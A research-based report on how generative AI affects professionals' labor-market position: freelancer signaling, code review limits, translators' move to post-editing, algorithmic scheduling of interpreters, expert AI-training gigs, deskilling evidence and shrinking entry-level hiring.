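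In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) measured what actually happened on the same platform, Freelancer.com, after it gave members on its more expensive plans a button that wrote a tailored cover letter in April 2023. Employers couldn't see who had used it. The data cover more than 5 million applications to over 100,000 jobs in web programming and online marketing. Applicants whose earlier letters had been poorly tailored improved the most. Across the market, the correlation between how well a letter was tailored and whether the employer started a private conversation with the applicant fell by 52 percent. It also fell for letters that applicants had written without the button.

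But Cui and colleagues found no change in the total number of hires, the amounts people asked for or what they earned. Their data end about five months after the launch, when letters still had some value. Employers also turned to other information. The correlation between callbacks and the platform's reputation score, based on earlier reviews, rose by 22 percent.

AI can even make some applications more informative. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Langburd Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, asked job candidates and entrepreneurs to write pitches with and without ChatGPT. Employers and investors then judged each person's expertise, and the researchers compared those judgments with the person's actual background. Access to ChatGPT increased errors by 4 to 9 percent on average, but it made judgments of people from non-English-speaking countries more accurate.

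Whether AI narrows the gap between experts and novices depends on whom it helps more. In an invented example, an expert's pitch would score 80 without AI and a novice's would score 50. If AI adds 5 points to the expert's score and 25 to the novice's, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 10. Now suppose the expert writes in a foreign language and scores only 55 without AI. If AI adds 25 points to her score and 10 to the novice's, the gap grows from 5 points to 20, because readers can now see what she knows. AI may therefore strengthen a foreign engineer's position with employers if her English used to hide her ability.

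### More code than people can check

Employers have limited time to check applications, and software developers have the same problem because someone has to review new code before it goes into a product.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers recorded 180 percent more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50 percent more projects, but released only 30 percent more finished versions.

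Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights shows how tight this limit is:

output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × review^−3)^(−1/3)

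Here both code and review start at 1. If the amount of code doubles and the amount of review stays the same, output rises by 21 percent. With unlimited code, it would rise by only 26 percent. Reviewers then become scarce, which should strengthen their bargaining position, at least until AI can also review code reliably.

Users have limited attention too. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps have appeared since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but use of new apps in their first three months has not increased. A larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The researchers can't tell whether the additional apps are bad or people haven't discovered them yet.

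### Does scarce attention make reputation more valuable?

If a flood of AI output leaves buyers unable to judge every work or applicant themselves, they might rely more on names they know and editors they trust. That would strengthen established professionals, because newcomers can copy their style but not their track record.

Several of these results are consistent with this. Employers on Freelancer.com gave more weight to past reviews, and evaluators in Cowgill and colleagues' experiments wanted more background checks and other costly evidence when candidates could use ChatGPT. Novels without AI text made up 63 percent of Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample but 73 percent of its best-selling 5 percent.

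On Upwork, however, Siddiq and Zhang found that reputation and credentials both came to carry less weight in fields exposed to AI. Their data run until March 2026, whereas Cui and colleagues' end in September 2023, so employers may have relied on reviews at first and later cared less about who did the work. The disagreement remains unresolved because the two studies also cover different platforms and kinds of work, and a fall in demand can appear as a loss of weight in Siddiq and Zhang's results.

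Reputation may also be a weaker guide than employers assume. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and everything else an employer could see on a profile explained only about 3 percent of the differences in programmers' ability. AI users can build reputations too. By 2026, novels with substantial AI text made up 31 percent of new entries to the top 25 in their genres. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that readers may become loyal to a pen name that publishes constantly.

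Editors can also fail to spot AI-generated writing. In 2026 the publisher Hachette canceled a horror novel after an outside analysis indicated that it was largely AI-generated. Readers may come to value publishers that check more carefully, and some creators hope readers will also value labels that certify human work.

None of these studies found that established names now charge more. If reputation becomes more valuable, the people most clearly hurt will be those who haven't had the chance to build one. The average job in Cui and colleagues' data attracted 51 applications. Freelancer.com ranks applications by the number and strength of each applicant's past reviews, so a capable newcomer starts near the bottom of the list.

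## What conditions do translators, interpreters and other affected professionals now face?

Translators were competing with cheap machine output long before ChatGPT. Google launched its translation service in 2006, and the neural systems introduced around 2016 were markedly better, according to Michigan Public (2024). Few countries license translation. Quebec, for example, reserves the title of certified translator for people who meet its professional association's requirements, but anyone may translate. A client who is satisfied with a machine's draft, or with a less experienced person's corrections to it, can therefore stop hiring expensive translators. Many translators still have work, but it has changed and often pays less.

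### From translating to post-editing

Many freelance translators get work through agencies. Agencies used to send them the original text and pay for a translation, usually by the word or, for subtitles, by the minute of video. Many agencies now machine-translate the text first and pay the freelancer to correct the result, a task called post-editing. They expect this to take much less time than translating, so they pay much less for it.

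In the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, Petr Čermoch, who subtitles television programs in Czech, describes a large agency that cut its rate by 70 percent when it made the switch. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts reports cuts of about half in her field. In Belgium, agencies pay about 40 percent less per word for post-editing than for translation, as Girletti and Lefer (2025), in *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction*, found. To earn as much per hour as before, a freelancer has to speed up by the ratio of the old rate to the new one:

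| | Translating | Post-editing | Speed needed for the same hourly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian agencies, average per word | €0.10 | about €0.06 | 1.7 times |
| Legal, financial and academic texts | full rate | about half | 2 times |
| Czech subtitles, per minute of video | $5.00 | $1.50 | 3.3 times |

Suppose a Belgian freelancer translates 400 words an hour and earns €40. At the post-editing rate of €0.06 a word, she must edit 667 words an hour to earn the same. If the machine's draft is poor and she can edit only 450, she earns €27. An hourly rate would make the agency pay for the extra time. Belgian freelancers overwhelmingly prefer hourly rates for post-editing, but agencies usually insist on paying by the word.

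Freelancers get a lower rate for post-editing machine translations, on the assumption that the machine has done most of the work. Some machine drafts save a lot of time, but a careful post-editor has to compare every sentence with the original. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese, told the Financial Times that this is two or three times harder than translating. Another translator described the stress of hurrying to protect her hourly income while still having to catch every error.

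Freelancers can refuse post-editing work. In a 2022 survey by the French translators' society, 57 percent of respondents said they did so because it was dull or paid too little. Many experienced translators told the Financial Times the same, and less skilled people are taking their place. If agencies can't easily tell careful post-editing from careless work, this is the same adverse selection that drives careful technical writers out of a market. Agencies may not mind, though. The newspaper was also told that more companies are dropping the human check altogether because they are increasingly satisfied with machine output.

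The newspaper calls this deskilling, meaning that the job now demands less skill. Autor and Thompson's work on accounting and inventory clerks helps explain why pay fell. Machines took over the most expert part of translation, which is working out how to express a meaning in another language, and left work that agencies believe more people can do. Rawson's complaint is consistent with this, because checking a translation thoroughly may take as much expertise as ever even though agencies don't pay for that much care.

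### Measured pay and reported worry

Three recent surveys describe how translators see their situation. Girletti and Lefer surveyed freelancers in Belgium. *Translators' Work-Related Quality of Life* (Sakamoto, Van Laar and colleagues, 2025) covers members of the Institute of Translation and Interpreting, a British professional body, and *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) covers members of Quebec's professional association.

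| | Place and date | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girletti and Lefer | Belgium, June–August 2024 | 176 | 38% satisfied with their income, 49% dissatisfied |
| Sakamoto and colleagues | Mostly UK, August–September 2024 | 381 | Just over a quarter feel fairly paid, about half do not |
| Bowker and Rodrigues | Quebec, November–December 2025 | 175 complete, others partial | 29% thinking of leaving because of AI, 18% undecided |

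The Belgian survey has the best evidence on pay because respondents reported the rates they charged. Agencies paid an average of about €0.10 per word for translation, the same as in a 2018 survey by the Belgian translators' association, so inflation has reduced what that rate buys. Clients who hired translators directly paid €0.12, down from €0.13. These clients also paid less for revision (correcting another person's translation), where the rate fell from €0.05 to €0.03.

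Freelancers' income depends on how much work they get as well as on their rates. In the British survey, 78 of the 212 people who wrote comments said they did not have enough work. *Lost in compensation* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025), which adds Switzerland to the Belgian data, also found falling rates and less work in those markets. It notes that 2024 was the first year in which most freelance translators in the annual European Language Industry Survey reported lower prices. According to Bowker and Rodrigues, the survey's 2025 and 2026 editions also include reports of less work. A passage from the 2026 edition, quoted in CIOL's *The landscape for linguists in 2026* (2026), describes an uneven shift toward specialized fields and consultancy, with "widespread concerns" across the industry.

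Conditions have also worsened for translators in the United States. The Financial Times reports that their share of employment has dropped by almost 20 percent from its peak, and that their typical wage is now consistently below the economy-wide average for the first time. These figures exclude freelancers, who probably did worse because they have no long-term contracts.

Fear of AI is harder to interpret. The Quebec question was about leaving because of AI, whereas the British one was about staying for at least five years, which 66 percent expected to do. The difference in results therefore doesn't show that Quebec's translators are much more pessimistic. They do have a specific reason to worry, because the Canadian government's Translation Bureau, the country's main employer of translators, plans to cut its workforce by 25 percent by 2030. Even so, the most common feeling about AI in Quebec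 was ambivalence, at 44 percent.

Many translators still like their profession. In Belgium, 64 percent were satisfied with their careers. The British respondents rated their working lives slightly higher than UK academics did in 2019, but scored much lower on control over their work, at 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.45.

Translators who did more post-editing felt less in control and less fairly paid, and thought the work made poorer use of their skills. Post-editing may be the cause, but translators already short of work may also be more likely to accept it. Across the group, post-editing made up an average of 23.5 percent of each person's translation work, and a third did none.

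The people who answer these surveys are probably not typical translators. The average British respondent was 54 and had 20 years of experience, and almost half of those in Quebec had more than 20. The surveys could understate the damage, because members of professional associations may have better clients than other translators, and people who have already left the profession are missing. They could also overstate it, because translators with a grievance may be more willing to spend 45 minutes on a questionnaire about AI.

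### How much of the decline is due to generative AI?

Much of this began before generative AI. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) found in *Lost in translation* that translator employment declined in American areas where more people used Google Translate after it became a phone app in 2010. Their full study, listed under Llanos-Paredes and Frey, compares 695 local labor markets.

A simple comparison between areas could mislead, because a city with many immigrants might both use Google Translate more and employ more hospital interpreters, which would hide any harm from the app. The researchers therefore also used an instrumental variable, something that affects translators' jobs only through how much people use the app. The result held, and placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none, supported it. Demand for foreign language skills, including Spanish, Chinese and German,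 also fell in other occupations.

A second study, *Does AI Replace Labor (yet) ?*, used Google's introduction of neural translation as a natural experiment. The number of translation jobs on a large freelance platform dropped considerably in the languages the new system covered. The drop was larger for standardized jobs than for creative ones.

Neither study concerns generative AI, and neither shows that translators' position must decline. US translation revenue rose from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, according to Convoco, even as translators lost jobs where machine translation spread. That increase of about 10 percent is below inflation for the period, unless the figures are already adjusted for it. Cheaper translation did not increase spending enough to save those jobs.

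Globalization and the agencies' own practices also weakened translators early on. Nikolić, Tonković and Díaz Cintas surveyed 1,966 audiovisual translators across Europe between June and September 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. *Working Conditions of Audiovisual Translators in Europe* (2026) reports that they were highly educated but worked in insecure conditions, in an industry that had become global and dependent on platforms. Experience already had little to do with income, so generative AI can't be what removed the pay premium for experienced translators.

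Agencies may be partly responsible for the rest, since they pay less than direct clients and set the terms of post-editing. British translators with a larger share of direct clients felt more in control and more fairly paid. But revenue at traditional language service companies also fell by 5.1 percent in 2025, while revenue at technology companies grew by nearly 20 percent, according to Slator's *Inside the USD 30 Billion Language Solutions and AI Market*. The whole market for language services and AI shrank by 2.7 percent to $30.85 billion. Some of the savings from AI must therefore have gone to clients and technology companies rather than agencies.

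In China, too, the translation industry's output fell in 2025, according to *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026), a newspaper article that cites an industry report. The official total excludes translation sold by technology companies, so the whole market may have grown. Language companies in China now deliver almost 30 percent of jobs without human work and use post-editing for about another 40 percent. The country has 6.9 million translation workers, and their number still grew by 0.9 percent a year.

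Generative AI has probably accelerated a decline that older machine translation, agencies and global competition began. Advertised translation projects on large online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release. In 2024, a majority of European freelancers in one survey reported lower prices, for the first time in that survey. No study separates the causes well enough to give each a percentage. For instance, translators' share of US employment fell over about five years, a period that may include more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

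### Which kinds of translation have held up?

Literary translators benefit from publishers' standards. Peng Tianyang, who runs a graduate school of translation in Beijing, says in 樊's article that no reputable publisher would print an unedited machine translation. He also points out that it is unclear whether translations made jointly by AI and people qualify for copyright, which gives publishers another reason to be careful. But publishers can still pay translators to correct machine drafts, and The Guardian's *‘Being Human Helps’* (2026) reports that European translators are moving into such work for lower pay. Publishers' demand for literary quality may therefore do more to protect translators' role than their pay.

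Law protects sworn translation, in which a translator with official authorization certifies documents such as birth certificates or court judgments. An authority that requires the certificate won't accept a chatbot's output, however accurate it is. A sworn translator can still use AI to prepare the draft, though, so fewer of them could handle the same number of documents. This protection also depends on legislators. Wisconsin considered bills that could have let AI replace court interpreters. They had stalled in committee by June 2025, but a bill with broader wording was on its way, according to the American Translators Association's *Think AI Should Replace Interpreters?*

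In American medicine, people stay involved both because of legal limits and because a mistake in a conversation about surgery could kill the patient. CHCF (2026), a California health foundation, found that health care organizations were trying AI as a support for human translators on low-risk material, such as instructions before a visit and reminders about preventive care, where a mistake may mean a missed appointment.

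Confidentiality gives translators weaker protection. A bank negotiating a merger can't paste its drafts into a public chatbot, but it can run a translation model on its own computers. It still needs someone both skilled and trustworthy to judge the result.

Much of this evidence comes from people with a stake in human translation, and none of it measures pay in the protected fields. The 2026 European survey does report some growth in demand in entertainment, arts and culture. Fewer than 30 percent of the Quebec respondents specialize in those fields, and respondents most often described their work as general translation.

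### LanguageLine's interpreters

Interpreters translate speech, often when a patient or defendant has a lot to lose. LanguageLine Solutions, a California company, employs about 3,400 interpreters, who work remotely by phone and video for hospitals, courts, banks and government agencies. They still have their jobs, but many say those jobs have become much worse.

Sara Ramirez, a Spanish interpreter in Texas, used to get a few minutes between calls. After LanguageLine introduced the scheduling software NiCE in 2025, she sometimes got 15 seconds, and the time of her break varied within her five-hour shift. *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI* (Thompson, 2026) includes similar accounts from other interpreters. In a survey of 161 workers by the Communications Workers of America, a union trying to organize them, most reported high levels of burnout and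 too little time between calls.

The company also cut their hours. Yves Valerus, a Haitian Creole interpreter in Brooklyn, sometimes learned at the end of a Thursday shift that she would have no paid work on Friday. Her income from LanguageLine fell by 18 percent between 2024 and 2025, according to tax forms described in the NPR investigation *How algorithms wreaked havoc with these workers' schedules and cut their pay* (Michigan Public, 2026). Other interpreters' forms showed declines of 5 to 34 percent, although one part-time worker's pay did not fall.

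Communications Workers of America's *LanguageLine Interpreters Speak Out* describes an earlier union survey that found an average wage of $20.19 an hour in mid-2025. The union recruited respondents through advertisements and workers' networks, and only 117 people answered, about 3 percent of the interpreters. The tax forms are better evidence of lost income than either survey, though they cover only a few people.

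The union also obtained contracts that help explain why shorter gaps matter. Public agencies pay LanguageLine by the minute, $0.84 on average for audio calls, but interpreters earn an hourly wage. Suppose each call lasts ten minutes:

| | Two minutes between calls | 15 seconds between calls |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes billed per hour | 50 | 58.5 |
| Paid by the client | $42.00 | $49.20 |
| Paid to the interpreter | $20.19 | $20.19 |

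The company would receive 17 percent more for the same wage. It also avoids paying for slow periods if it can cancel shifts at short notice, so the interpreters bear the risk that few clients will call.

LanguageLine's interpreters can't easily protect themselves by finding a second job, because the company bars them from working for competing language services even when it cuts their hours. If an interpreter could take calls for a competitor when LanguageLine canceled her Friday shift, she would lose less income and could more credibly threaten to leave.

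No one has shown that AI interpretation causes any of these conditions. LanguageLine told NPR that demand was lower than it had expected, partly because of the current administration's policies, and that it was trying to make schedules more stable. NiCE is forecasting and scheduling software, and retailers used similar tools more than a decade ago. Better software could also give people longer breaks if managers set it up to do so.

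LanguageLine now sells AI interpretation in ten languages. The company says callers can switch to a person at any time by pressing 0. It also says that it is testing AI on routine tasks its interpreters rarely handle, and that it doesn't aim to cut jobs. Its guide, *AI Interpreting*, gives a patient's request for a blanket as an example of a suitable use.

If AI handles the easy calls, interpreters will be left with more of the difficult ones, which should raise their pay under Autor and Thompson's framework. LanguageLine's pay practices give little reason to expect higher pay soon. In the union's 2025 survey, 70 percent of interpreters who had advanced to more complex calls said they got no raise.

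Even licensed professionals can face this kind of pressure, because a license keeps unqualified people out of the job but doesn't stop employers from monitoring the work. CapRadio's *Kaiser nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026) reports that call-center nurses at Kaiser, a large health care provider in California, say AI and surveillance tools put speed and savings ahead of quality and safety. By September 2026, call-time monitoring had become an issue in their contract talks, according to *Kaiser nurses push back on AI monitoring of call times* (Twenter, 2026).

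### Professionals paid to train AI

Some translators and professionals in other fields have moved into work for AI developers. *The Redundant Expert* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes platforms that hire doctors, lawyers, bankers, software engineers and screenwriters by the hour to judge and correct the output of AI models. A lawyer might point out a liability that a model missed when drafting a contract clause.

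This gives developers access to knowledge that experts find hard to explain. In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell, and economists long expected such knowledge to protect professionals from automation. But a lawyer doesn't have to explain how she recognizes a bad clause. If she and many other reviewers choose the better answer from enough pairs, developers can train a model to produce the kind of answer those reviewers prefer.

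Pay exceeds £100 an hour in some cases, according to the essay, but the work comes in temporary gigs, so the hourly rate is a poor guide to annual income. Someone who gets ten hours a week at £100 an hour for 20 weeks earns £20,000, while a full-time job at £15 an hour pays about £31,000 a year and probably includes holidays and sick pay.

People with few alternatives have little power to negotiate. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler wrote in Wired that she took up AI training because entertainment work had dried up and she needed money for rent and groceries. Employment in the US film and sound recording industries fell by 28 percent between July 2022 and May 2026, from 450,000 to 326,000. The decline began before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't account for all of it, but the job losses still left screenwriters with worse alternatives.

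Experts who sell their judgment to AI developers may be reducing the value of their own profession, but refusing would do them little good. Suppose a developer needs 500 of a country's 10,000 contract lawyers to train a model and offers each of them $20,000, and the finished model lowers every contract lawyer's income by $5,000 a year. The profession receives $10 million once and loses $50 million every year. Each lawyer is still better off accepting, because the developer would replace anyone who refused with one of the other 9,500, and the lawyer who refused would lose the $5,000 a year anyway. The profession could protect itself only if nearly all its members refused, and even that would fail if the developer could train the model on published contracts or hire lawyers abroad.

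## Do professionals lose skills, and who trains the next generation?

When an agency switches from translation to post-editing, which means correcting machine drafts, the job demands less skill, at least in the agency's view. A translator who post-edits for years may get worse at translating, and a newcomer who has only post-edited may never learn to translate. People call all three deskilling, but they affect bargaining power differently.

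The classic account of redesigned jobs is *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) by the American Marxist writer Harry Braverman. He argued that managers separate the planning of work from its execution, so that management holds the knowledge craftsmen used to have and lower-paid workers carry out the simplified steps. Redesigning a job this way immediately improves the employer's outside option, because more people can fill it. The redesign doesn't change what the worker knows, so a good translator can still offer her skill to other clients.

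A professional who loses a skill through lack of practice has worse outside options. She may not notice while every client accepts corrected machine drafts, but she can no longer compete for better-paid work that requires more than correcting them. Newcomers who never acquire the skill have little to bargain with, while people who already have it may face less competition later.

### Do experienced workers lose skills they stop using?

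The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some doctors now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, though this is image recognition, not generative AI. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced Polish endoscopists who had started using such a system but still did some examinations without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that in examinations without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients before the system was introduced and 22.4 percent afterward.

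Sánchez treats this result as suggestive, not established, because it comes from a single before-and-after comparison. For example, the patients whom doctors examined without AI may have differed between the two periods.

A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and finally without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more:

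| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group. A fall as steep as the Polish one would have given an odds ratio of about 0.73, where 1 means no change. For the experienced doctors, the 95 percent confidence interval was 0.76 to 1.12, so a loss that large is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

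The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced group did the last phase about 17 months after the first, and ordinary practice over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unassisted detection, but it has the same weakness.

The timing of the tests may explain the disagreement. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI in other examinations, whereas Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors who no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once people stop using the system. If so, an endoscopist who moved to a hospital without AI would be at a disadvantage only briefly, and her bargaining position would hardly change.

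### Do people learn less when AI helps?

Someone who never learned a skill can't recover it with a few weeks of practice. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a software library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had access to an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

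The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. AI users did not finish significantly faster on average, and some spent up to 11 minutes writing to the assistant.

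Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
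| Had it write code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions. Still, those who asked only about concepts learned about as much as the group without AI, which suggests that using an assistant doesn't have to reduce learning.

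InfoQ (2026) describes the participants as mostly junior engineers, but 29 of the 52 had at least seven years of coding experience. The experiment is therefore better evidence about programmers learning a new tool than about how a beginner becomes a programmer. Participants also took the quiz right after the tasks, received a flat fee, and were told to work as fast as they could. Someone who expected to use Trio for years would have had more reason to learn it. On the other hand, Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with coding agents, which require less thought about what to ask.

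Employers may find it hard to make trainees practice without AI. In two of the pilot studies, 25 to 35 percent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which Wiles and colleagues gave AI to consultants with no technical background. The consultants could do data science with it but not after losing access, and the researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton. In Cruces and colleagues' experiment in Argentina, however, people who had used the assistant did slightly better afterward. Their task was to write an office email, which most adults can already attempt, so they had less to learn than the programmers did.

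A programmer who never learns to debug may earn less if employers still need that skill, because she can offer little beyond what an AI assistant already provides. If AI becomes reliable enough to find its own errors, knowing how to debug won't affect what programmers earn.

### Freelancers who learn through paid work

A redesigned job can also cause people to lose skills, because they practice what they are paid to do. Rajpal (2026) argues in *From Producing to Validating* that freelancers are especially vulnerable to this. It is a position paper that makes this prediction without testing it.

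Rajpal argues that something like post-editing is spreading beyond translation, as clients generate routine text or code themselves and then pay a freelancer less to correct it. Employees can learn from colleagues, code reviews and employer-funded courses, but freelancers build their skills mainly through client work. A content writer who used to spend her week writing now spends it correcting AI-generated text. As AI improves, clients need fewer corrections too, and she is left without her old skill or a new one. Rajpal calls this "compounding" deskilling.

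Outside translation, Rajpal relies partly on interviews from an unfinished study. He also cites Jin Kim and colleagues, who found that people pay less for AI-assisted work even when its quality is the same.

Freelancers do try to learn in other ways. *Upskilling with Generative AI* (Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) found that freelancers increasingly use AI to study new skills but don't fully trust it, and that checking its answers creates extra work. They also want a credible way to show clients what they have learned. Learning data analysis gives a freelancer no bargaining power until a client believes she can do it.

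None of these studies measured freelancers' skills over time or compared them with employees' skills, so the claim that freelancers lose skill fastest is only a prediction. People can also learn by correcting AI output. The programmers with the highest quiz scores let the assistant write the code and then worked out what it did, although there were only two of them. A post-editor who earns a few cents per word has little time to study the output this way.

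### Fewer jobs for beginners

Salaried professionals also learn much of their work on the job, but they have to be hired first. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks hiring through the records of ADP, a large American payroll company, and sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Its latest version, from August 2026, covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three.

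In June 2026, the exposed occupations had 89 young workers for every 100 they had in 2022. If they had kept pace, they would have had 110, so they were 19 percent short. The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and young workers' base pay has hardly changed so far. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

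The researchers stress that this doesn't prove AI is the cause. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, and some of these differences account for part of the gap. The next table compares employment growth for 22-to-25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations:

| Differences between occupations taken into account | Shortfall in the most exposed fifth |
|---|---|
| None | 18 percentage points |
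| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 |
| All three | 8 (could be due to chance) |

Adjusting for education changes the estimate most, but the change is hard to interpret. If graduates who studied during the pandemic learned less, employers might avoid them for reasons unrelated to AI, and the lower, adjusted estimate would be better. But AI may also hurt graduates because it can reproduce what they learned from textbooks, in which case the adjustment would remove part of AI's effect.

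Critics have raised other objections:

- Frank and colleagues found that jobs exposed to AI were already deteriorating before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that exposed occupations boomed early in the pandemic and then fell back, but by November 2022 they had returned to roughly their earlier position relative to other occupations. They then kept falling behind for more than three years.
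- Lambert and Schindler, who used online profiles and job postings, found that remote work explains much of the link between AI exposure and hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted fewer young hires.
- A large national survey shows a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 2 percentage points in the survey, which could be due to chance, and 13 points in the payroll data.

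The last objection seems the most serious for claims about young workers in general. It matters less for many professionals, because the two sources show similar gaps, 21 and 23 points, in professional, information and financial services. The sources differ most in education, health care and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain part of that difference.

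Comparing employers avoids some of these problems. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, combined LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements from more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised at least one job for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so.

In the May 2026 version of the paper, junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. Within six quarters, it then fell by about 9 percent at adopters relative to the other firms. Senior employment at adopters kept growing as before. The junior decline was concentrated in occupations with high AI exposure and came mainly from slower hiring. Tasks that AI can do also became less common in adopters' advertisements for juniors, but juniors did not take over senior tasks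 instead. This is evidence against the hope that beginners with AI would start on more advanced work.

Adopters are unusual firms, however. They average about 546 employees, compared with 108 at other firms, and more than half are in information or professional services. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that adopters' junior hiring is especially sensitive to interest rates, and the decline remains when they allow for different trends in each industry. But a firm that adopts AI may have been planning to reorganize anyway. The results also don't show how many junior jobs disappeared nationwide, because other firms may have hired some of the people adopters turned away.

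The decline also began puzzlingly early, in the first quarter of 2023, when few firms could have handed much work to ChatGPT. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over, since it is easier not to hire people than to dismiss them later. If employers expected too much of AI, hiring could recover. But newer agents have made those expectations more realistic, and the gap in the payroll data was still widening in mid-2026.

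### How beginners pay for their training

Beginners have usually done routine work in exchange for training, as junior associates in law firms do when they review documents. In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) ask what happens to this arrangement when AI can do the routine work. In their model (explained in Kellogg Insight, 2026), an apprentice has no money to pay an expert and can't simply promise to pay later. She gives the expert her labor instead, and the expert stretches out the training to get more of it.

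AI makes beginners' work less valuable, which gives experts less reason to take them on as apprentices. But it may also make fully trained people more productive, which makes training more valuable. The net effect depends on the "expertise leverage ratio", which the retitled version of *Training in the Age of AI* defines as the output of a fully trained graduate divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above Euler's number, *e* (about 2.72), apprenticeships are at least as profitable as they were before AI. If the ratio is lower, training gets shorter and may stop altogether.

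A simplified version with invented figures shows where *e* comes from. Suppose that a trained accountant produces $200,000 a year and that both sides discount the future by 20 percent a year. The apprentice works for free but can leave at any time with what she has learned. To keep her, the expert has to hold back enough knowledge that staying is always worth it. The longer he wants her to stay, the less she can know at the start:

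starting output = graduate's output × *e*^(−0.2 × years of training)

expert's gain = starting output × years of training

(Her output grows by 20 percent a year as she learns, which cancels out the discounting, so each year is worth as much to the expert as the first.)

The expert gains most when training lasts five years and the apprentice starts out producing 1/*e*, or 37 percent, of what a graduate produces. If AI can already produce that much, nobody needs an apprentice at that level. She has to start with more knowledge, so the expert has less left to teach her in exchange for her labor.

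| Graduate's output with AI | Output of a novice who just beats AI | Ratio | Years of training | Expert's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $50,000 | 4 | 5 | $368,000 |
| $200,000 | $100,000 | 2 | 3.5 | $347,000 |
| $200,000 | $160,000 | 1.25 | 1.1 | $179,000 |
| $500,000 | $160,000 | 3.1 | 5 | $920,000 |

If teaching takes $200,000 worth of the expert's time, he refuses to take an apprentice in the third case. In the fourth, AI does just as much of the beginner's work but makes graduates so productive that a long apprenticeship is profitable again. A ratio above *e* means that somebody will want to train the apprentice, but it doesn't guarantee her good terms. In this version, she still works for free for five years.

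The result is theoretical, and loans or tuition fees could sustain training by letting apprentices pay in money. Employers have another reason to hesitate, though. In the Silicon Continent essay *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano points out that a competitor can hire a trained employee and benefit from skills it did not pay for. Suppose a trainee costs her firm $80,000 a year and produces work worth the same amount. The firm loses nothing on her training if she leaves after five years. If AI reduces the value of her work to $30,000 a year, the firm will have lost $250,000 by the time she leaves, and a competitor can use the money it saved on training to offer her a raise.

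### Weaker juniors now, scarcer experts later

Fewer entry-level jobs immediately reduce juniors' bargaining power. A graduate with one offer instead of three has a worse outside option and may accept lower pay or less training to get started. The effect on experienced professionals takes longer and may instead increase their bargaining power.

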